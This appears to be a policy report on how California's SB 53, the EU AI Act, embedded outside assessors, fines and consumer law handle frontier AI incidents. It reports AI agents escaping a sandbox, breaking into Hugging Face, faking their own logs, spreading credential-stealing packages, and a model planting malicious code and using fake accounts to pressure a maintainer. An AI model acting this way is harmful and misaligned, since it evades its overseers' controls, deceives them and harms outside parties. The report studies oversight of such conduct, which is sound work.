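| 10 August | A California official tells legislators that the case fell below the reporting threshold |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests to developers |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

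OpenAI told the public within about a day of making the connection, but its staff had seen warning signs about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant those signs were, and admits that some of the signs should have led to an earlier response.

The public learned this only in late August. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention May. The company called its findings preliminary, so the people writing the statement may not have known about May. Still, a reader in July would have thought OpenAI had noticed the problem within days.

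Outside investigators could not settle the question either. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, studied the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. The only account of who knew what in May therefore comes from OpenAI.

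### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four categories of "critical safety incident" and gives a developer 15 days to report one to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face case "did not meet the threshold".

| SB 53 covers | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
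| Theft of, changes to or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, if this causes death or injury | No known injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its models, but there were no known injuries |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

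The third category is the most surprising because a developer has to report a loss of control only after it has hurt someone. Yet SB 53 names loss of control as a danger, and OpenAI called this case a "warning shot" about it.

The fourth category does not require an injury, but it excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that this rules out the kind of test OpenAI was running. That conclusion seems hasty, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Some agents faked parts of their own activity logs, and about 1,200 found a message board that OpenAI had not meant to exist.

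A developer could dispute whether the episode showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk, since that is a matter of judgment. It could also dispute whether the main model involved was a frontier model, because SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and OpenAI has described the model only as comparable in scale to the released GPT-5.6 Sol. California's answer is therefore defensible, but a different official could have reached the opposite conclusion. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the hack.

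The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a fair reason for a law on catastrophic AI risk to leave out ordinary data breaches, but not models that escape and attack another company.

A report in July would not have added much. The fifteen-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public statement. The public could not have read the report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), the office can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, and its first summary of incidents is due from 2027.

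Reporting could have helped if the deadline had started in late May. The state would then have learned of the agent's unauthorised internet access in mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. But the law would have had to cover such access before it harmed anyone, and the team that saw it would have had to recognise it as reportable.

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, explains that this definition fits models badly because lawmakers wrote it for AI systems, meaning models set up for a particular use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for the models themselves.

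| Outcome in the AI Act | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to someone's health | None known |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure in EU law |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | No public evidence of a serious enough breach |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful, because "property" seems to mean physical objects |

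On a literal reading of the law, OpenAI had no duty to report, but the Commission reads it more broadly. Its guidelines count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to the model as reportable. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, requires a report if a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to such a breach. Both texts give the example of a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. Herbosch persuasively infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, although neither text binds a court.

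A second difficulty is that the AI Act applies to models on the EU market and may not cover purely internal ones. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the break-in. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that a proper report then had to cover the prototype too. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

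California's SB 53 covers internal models but very few incidents, while the EU's AI Act, as the Commission reads it, covers more incidents but perhaps not those caused only by internal models.

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but not about one in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. The RubyGems incident looks like a cyberattack by a model, so the dispute is probably over whether it was "serious", a word that neither the guidelines nor the Code defines precisely. Herbosch adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an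 Australian government health portal.

### The attack during a British test

Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted. It published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October 2026. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

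Here a government body was running the test, so the state did not depend on a developer's report. The public waited about three months for these two accounts.

Neither reporting duty clearly covers this case. Three of SB 53's categories don't apply because nobody was hurt. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer, but Mythos 5 deceived a stranger. In the EU, the duty to report would depend on whether an attack that failed to do harm is a serious cybersecurity breach. Herbosch thinks developers should report a near miss if it reveals a material increase in systemic risk, but notes that the current rules leave this unclear.

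### The Commission asks for more

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face case from a company's blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). His complaint may be too harsh given OpenAI's notification, unless that came after the post. But the AI Office could not have punished a late report in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

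The Commission's tone hardened after that. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the information requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews reporting that the requests covered the Hugging Face case and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied to the incidents.

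In November the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the subjects:

- how many incidents had occurred
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor

A regulator with a working reporting system would not need to ask the first of these questions, because it would already have a count, or at least know which incidents the companies considered serious. Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations.

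### What the companies volunteered and what the law obtained

| Information | How it came out | Did a frontier AI law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's public post | No |
| OpenAI's responsibility for it | OpenAI's public statement | No |
| OpenAI's notice to the AI Office | OpenAI told the regulator | Probably, on the Commission's reading |
| The warning signs in May | OpenAI's August report | No |
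| The agents' faked logs | METR and Redwood Research, with access from OpenAI | No |
| The hijacking of a German website by agents in May | A Reuters report in September that tied OpenAI to it | Unclear |
| The number of incidents and their effects in the EU | The Commission's questions | Yes, the companies must answer |

The law played a small part, and little of that part is public. It may have had some indirect effect, because a company that expects questions from a regulator has a reason to publish its own account first. But OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to publish. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and called in forensic specialists, so someone else might have identified OpenAI's models first.

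The German case suggests that the public may not learn of an attack for months unless an outside party publicises it. OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked the site in May, but the public heard about it only in September, from journalists. Companies that have disclosed no incidents may still have had some. In July, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed a model escaping containment. Meta disclosed incidents of unauthorised access later in the summer.

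### Widening the duty to report

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face case. He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the model's actions had "demonstrably" increased that risk.

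Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but on 22 August *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company wanted SB 53 amended to "expand safeguards". OpenAI had already disclosed the incident by then, so a stricter duty would burden it less than it would burden a rival with undisclosed incidents.

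In September, Newsom issued an executive order asking state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown.

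None of this had changed SB 53's definition by early December. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that Newsom planned another order to help agencies prepare for them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised "full incident reporting" and will probably be the one to decide whether to call a special session.

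The most detailed proposal comes from the legal think tank LawAI, in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. It would make four kinds of event reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not they cause harm:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or copying of unreleased model weights
- a model getting around its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously
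- damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it

A developer can observe these events, so it would not first have to judge whether catastrophic risk had increased. The duty would also cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. This would end the argument over whether OpenAI's prototype was large enough to be covered.

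LawAI's proposal would also let the state investigate incidents. At present, a developer only has to give the incident's date, explain why it counts, disclose any internal use of the model and describe what happened in "short and plain" terms. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a follow-up. Under the proposal, the state could compel records and testimony and examine the systems involved, and developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to ask how OpenAI handled the signs in May, but the state could use these powers to find out.

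A wider duty could produce too many reports. Models often get around some control during testing, for example to find an answer they were not supposed to see. If a developer reported every such case, the state could miss the serious ones, as happens when banks over-report in Takáts's model. The state could reduce this problem by asking for monthly totals of minor cases, and for prompt reports only when a model reaches an outside network or another company's systems.

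A duty to report incidents could lead developers to look less hard for them, as could a duty to report dangerous users. LawAI would therefore require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Herbosch suggests rewarding candour as well, perhaps with a safe harbour like the one in aviation, which protects people from sanctions if they report. But a safe harbour could also protect a company whose carelessness caused the incident, so it would work better if it covered penalties for the incident but not for ignoring earlier warnings.

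## What penalties and outside checks can keep self-enforcement honest?

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident or for breaking its own safety framework. Whether that deters anyone depends on how much the developer gains from the breach and how likely the state is to catch it. In the simplest economic model, a breach pays if:

*gain > chance of being caught × penalty*

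Being caught here means that the authorities find the breach, prove it and impose the penalty.

### When does breaking the rule pay?

Suppose a developer with a yearly revenue of $20 billion has promised to finish certain safety tests before each release. Its new model should raise revenue by 5%, and skipping the tests would bring the release forward by four weeks. The gain is:

*$20 billion × 4/52 × 5% ≈ $77 million*

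The table assumes a 50% chance of being caught. In the last row, a government bars the company for three months from a market worth 20% of its revenue.

| Penalty | Size | Expected penalty | Does the breach pay? | Chance of being caught that would deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, maximum for one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | Yes | None is high enough |
| AI Act, maximum of 3% of turnover | $600 million | $300 million | No | 13% |
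| AI Act, a tenth of the maximum | $60 million | $30 million | Yes | None is high enough |
| Loss of market access | $1 billion | $500 million | No | 8% |

The California fine equals about 26 minutes of this company's revenue. A company with revenue of $500 million, the level above which SB 53 requires a framework, would still gain about $1.9 million from the same breach. The attorney general could try to count one release as several violations, but would have to prove at least 77 to cancel the larger company's gain.

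A fixed fine also deters companies less as they grow. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7 times in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. The AI Act's percentage-based maximum fine rises with revenue, but regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a much smaller fine would not deter the company in the example.

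China instead keeps a chatbot off the market until officials approve it, so a provider can't profit from failing a test that they check. This is the strongest of the three penalties where it applies, but it doesn't affect OpenAI, which does not offer ChatGPT in China.

The United States may already have an informal system for blocking releases. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't tell which precautions would get its model approved, so the threat of a blocked release gives it little reason to keep any particular promise.

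The California fine also looks small compared with the harm it is meant to prevent. SB 53 counts damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic. A breach that adds a 1% chance of such damage has an expected cost to society of $10 million, ten times the maximum fine.

### What the formula leaves out

A breach can harm a company in other ways besides fines. If a scandal drove away 1% of the example company's business for a year, the company would lose $200 million. A finding that the company broke its own rule would also help people who sue it, as British Columbia is suing OpenAI. Safety researchers may also resign or talk to journalists, which is a serious threat to a company competing for a small number of experts.

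Competition can increase the gain from skipping the tests. The example assumes that a delay costs only four weeks of extra sales, but customers who move to a rival may stay there. If the delay also cost the company 2% of its revenue over the following year, the gain would rise by $400 million, to $477 million. The breach would then be profitable even with a 50% chance of being caught and fined the AI Act's maximum. Jared Kaplan made much the same argument when he defended the end of Anthropic's promise to pause. Binding competitors to the same rule reduces this part of the gain, but can't remove it if some of them are beyond the regulator's reach.

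Bad publicity, lawsuits and fines all depend on somebody finding out. In frontier AI, the company usually holds the evidence.

### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator that works inside a developer with access like an employee's, under agreed terms on what it may publish. Previously, most outside evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the argument. The argument is still sound, because questioning a company's chatbot cannot show whether the company's staff respond to alarms.

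Government inspectors have long worked on site in banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) identifies a METR pilot in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment at an AI developer. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

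The next attempt shows how much an outside check depends on access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or see infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise. Anthropic announced in October that it was starting with METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

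In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give terms for two of them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
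| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and some researchers | A handful of models, with their written reasoning, and selected tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information |
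| Other limits | Anthropic has no veto over reports | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the fact independently | Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR, its third assessor, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion.

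The developers chose all of these assessors. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. But METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. On payment, these arrangements are better than the audits in Gujarat before the trial, when plants both chose and paid their auditors.

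Two of OpenAI's limits could have mattered in the Hugging Face case. Transluce could not publish a finding about a model like the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage. Finding out who knew about the warning signs in May would depend heavily on conversations with employees, and Apollo could not report what they said unless OpenAI confirmed it or other evidence supported it. Apollo could at least disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, and Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined.

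Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to do it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### How METR corrected Anthropic

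Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. METR's review and its separate November assessment gave good reason to doubt that claim.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Its main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

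| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range from other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

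METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have produced a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling that plausibly comes from AI. Someone could therefore consider it met by counting the whole speed-up, though others could reasonably object that only AI's part counts.

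The problem with Anthropic's August figure was how it was presented. The evidence is so uncertain that the figure itself may not have been wrong, but Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public learned of Anthropic's private doubts only because an outsider had read both versions.

METR had also corrected Anthropic before. It criticised the February report's section on automated research, then published a second review in which it anticipated Anthropic's changes and said it expected the company to revise the public text accordingly. An outside reviewer with no legal power can therefore improve a company's self-assessment, as long as the company cares what the reviewer publishes.

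METR's reviews have not given elected officials the evidence. In November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in the assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

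Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence against bias, but Anthropic could still refuse to let METR back in after an unwelcome report, because no law obliges it to do so.

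### Enforcing a promise through consumer law

Consumer law can also hold a company to its public promises. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, was investigating the two companies. On 14 October, the agency sent both formal demands for documents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. According to the same report, the FTC also planned to make top AI executives testify about their products.

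The request for marketing materials makes sense because US law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Suppose a developer tells business customers that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one without such tests. The FTC would have to prove that the statement was misleading and that it mattered to customers' decisions, but not that any law required the tests or that the model was dangerous.

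The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive statement. It first gets an order against the company, then seeks penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's revenue in the previous year, three times the AI Act's maximum percentage for developers of general-purpose models, but it came seven years after the order.

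The Facebook case also shows that outside checks can fail. The 2012 order required regular independent assessments of the company's privacy programme. In 2017, the accounting firm PwC concluded that the programme was working effectively, even though Facebook had learned during the assessed period that the data of millions of users had improperly reached the consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

Another weakness of consumer law for AI safety is that it mainly protects customers. Someone harmed by a model's cyberattack may never have read the developer's promises, let alone relied on them. The FTC can also call a practice unfair if it causes substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid, but unfairness is harder to prove than a broken promise. And consumer law, like SB 53, gives lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer promises.

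### Which failure would each proposal cure?

In 2025, Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed third-party compliance reviews, which would check whether a developer is following its safety framework. These would work well when a company ignores a clear rule. A reviewer would have needed only a few minutes to compare Grok Code Fast 1's score with xAI's limit on lying. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the reviewer would have had to decide what OpenAI's rule meant. A reviewer who adopted the company's reading, as EY did with Facebook's definitions, would have found no breach. Reviewers also can't fix a framework that is too weak. Illinois will require annual reviews of this kind from 2028.

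A developer that chooses its reviewer can replace a strict one, as X replaced FTI. To prevent this, a public body could assign the reviewers and pay them from a fee on all developers. The Gujarat trial is strong evidence for this approach, at least where someone can repeat the measurements. In Illinois, this change would probably do more to make audits independent than the state's existing ban on financial interests.

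Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments license private regulators. The government would set the required outcomes, and each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. These regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving the outcomes, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed. The proposal is meant to make up for the government's lack of expertise and speed.

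Private regulation seems better suited to harms that officials can count, such as fraud. If the government can't measure whether a private regulator has reduced catastrophic risk, it can't easily tell a good regulator from a lenient one, and developers will be tempted to hire the lenient ones. The small number of developers makes this worse, because a private regulator with two clients could lose half its income by being strict with one of them.

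Zhu makes a much more modest proposal, that developers list every material change to their frameworks. This would address silent revision, and it is the easiest of these proposals to carry out, since the developer already knows what it changed. Anyone could check the list by comparing the old and new public versions.

ARI's proposal deals directly with weak frameworks. It would have the federal government set minimum standards for them, in five areas of risk:

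- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- hacking
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

The proposal covers developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained or begun training a model using at least 10²⁶ operations. Unlike SB 53, it would require each framework to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. The regulator would update the standards regularly, and could relax a technical requirement only if the public's margin of safety did not shrink. A developer could not do what xAI did with its limit on lying if that limit had become part of the federal minimum.

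ARI separates two judgments that the Illinois audit largely merges. Compliance assurance checks whether a developer follows its framework, and the government could eventually share this work with accredited private firms. Adequacy assurance checks whether the framework is good enough, and the government would never delegate that. At first, the government would do all the examinations. Later, each developer would also hire an accredited firm for each area of risk. In the last phase, the developer would choose one firm and the government would assign another, while government examiners kept a share of the work. Officials could then see whether the chosen firms were regularly more lenient than the assigned ones.

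The government could also stop a dangerous activity immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, and they would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That requirement is a better safeguard than unspecified criteria. But the plan still relies on officials to recognise an inadequate framework, and the science for doing so is immature. A mistaken standard could also be hard to lower. ARI partly allows for such mistakes by letting the whole scheme expire after nine years unless Congress renews it.

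### Money, secrets and a shortage of assessors

Money is probably the easiest practical problem. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, or 200 times California's maximum fine for a violation, so the company must have reasons to invest other than avoiding the fine. But the developer is also directing this money towards its own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially, and acknowledges there is no settled system for funding them.

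Confidentiality is harder because some secrets are worth protecting. Details of how AI speeds up a company's research could help competitors speed up theirs, and details of a weakness in its monitoring could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers vet assessors, control what they take off site and make them wait before working for a competitor. In return, assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and developers could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

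Redactions matter less if a public authority can read the full text. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's governance. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take serious unresolved concerns to a government body. ARI proposes requiring developers to file confidential quarterly reports on automated AI research and to report major changes within four business days. Such reports would let officials see the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld from the British committee, without revealing it to competitors.

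The shortage of qualified people may last longest. ARI states that there is no healthy market for independent verifiers today. METR's assessment at Anthropic allows a rough estimate of how many people the plan would need. It took about 28 person-weeks and covered one area of risk. At that rate, examining each of six developers twice a year in all five areas would require about 36 full-time assessors.

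That is close to the number of people who work on AI safety in the EU's AI Office. Even at $1 million each, that many people would cost less than one day's revenue for the developer in the earlier example. More would be needed in practice, because ARI wants continuous examination and METR answered a fairly narrow question. But few people can do the work, and the developers are trying to hire many of them. METR is already assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. Waiting periods between employers protect secrets and independence, but they further reduce the number of people available at any one time.
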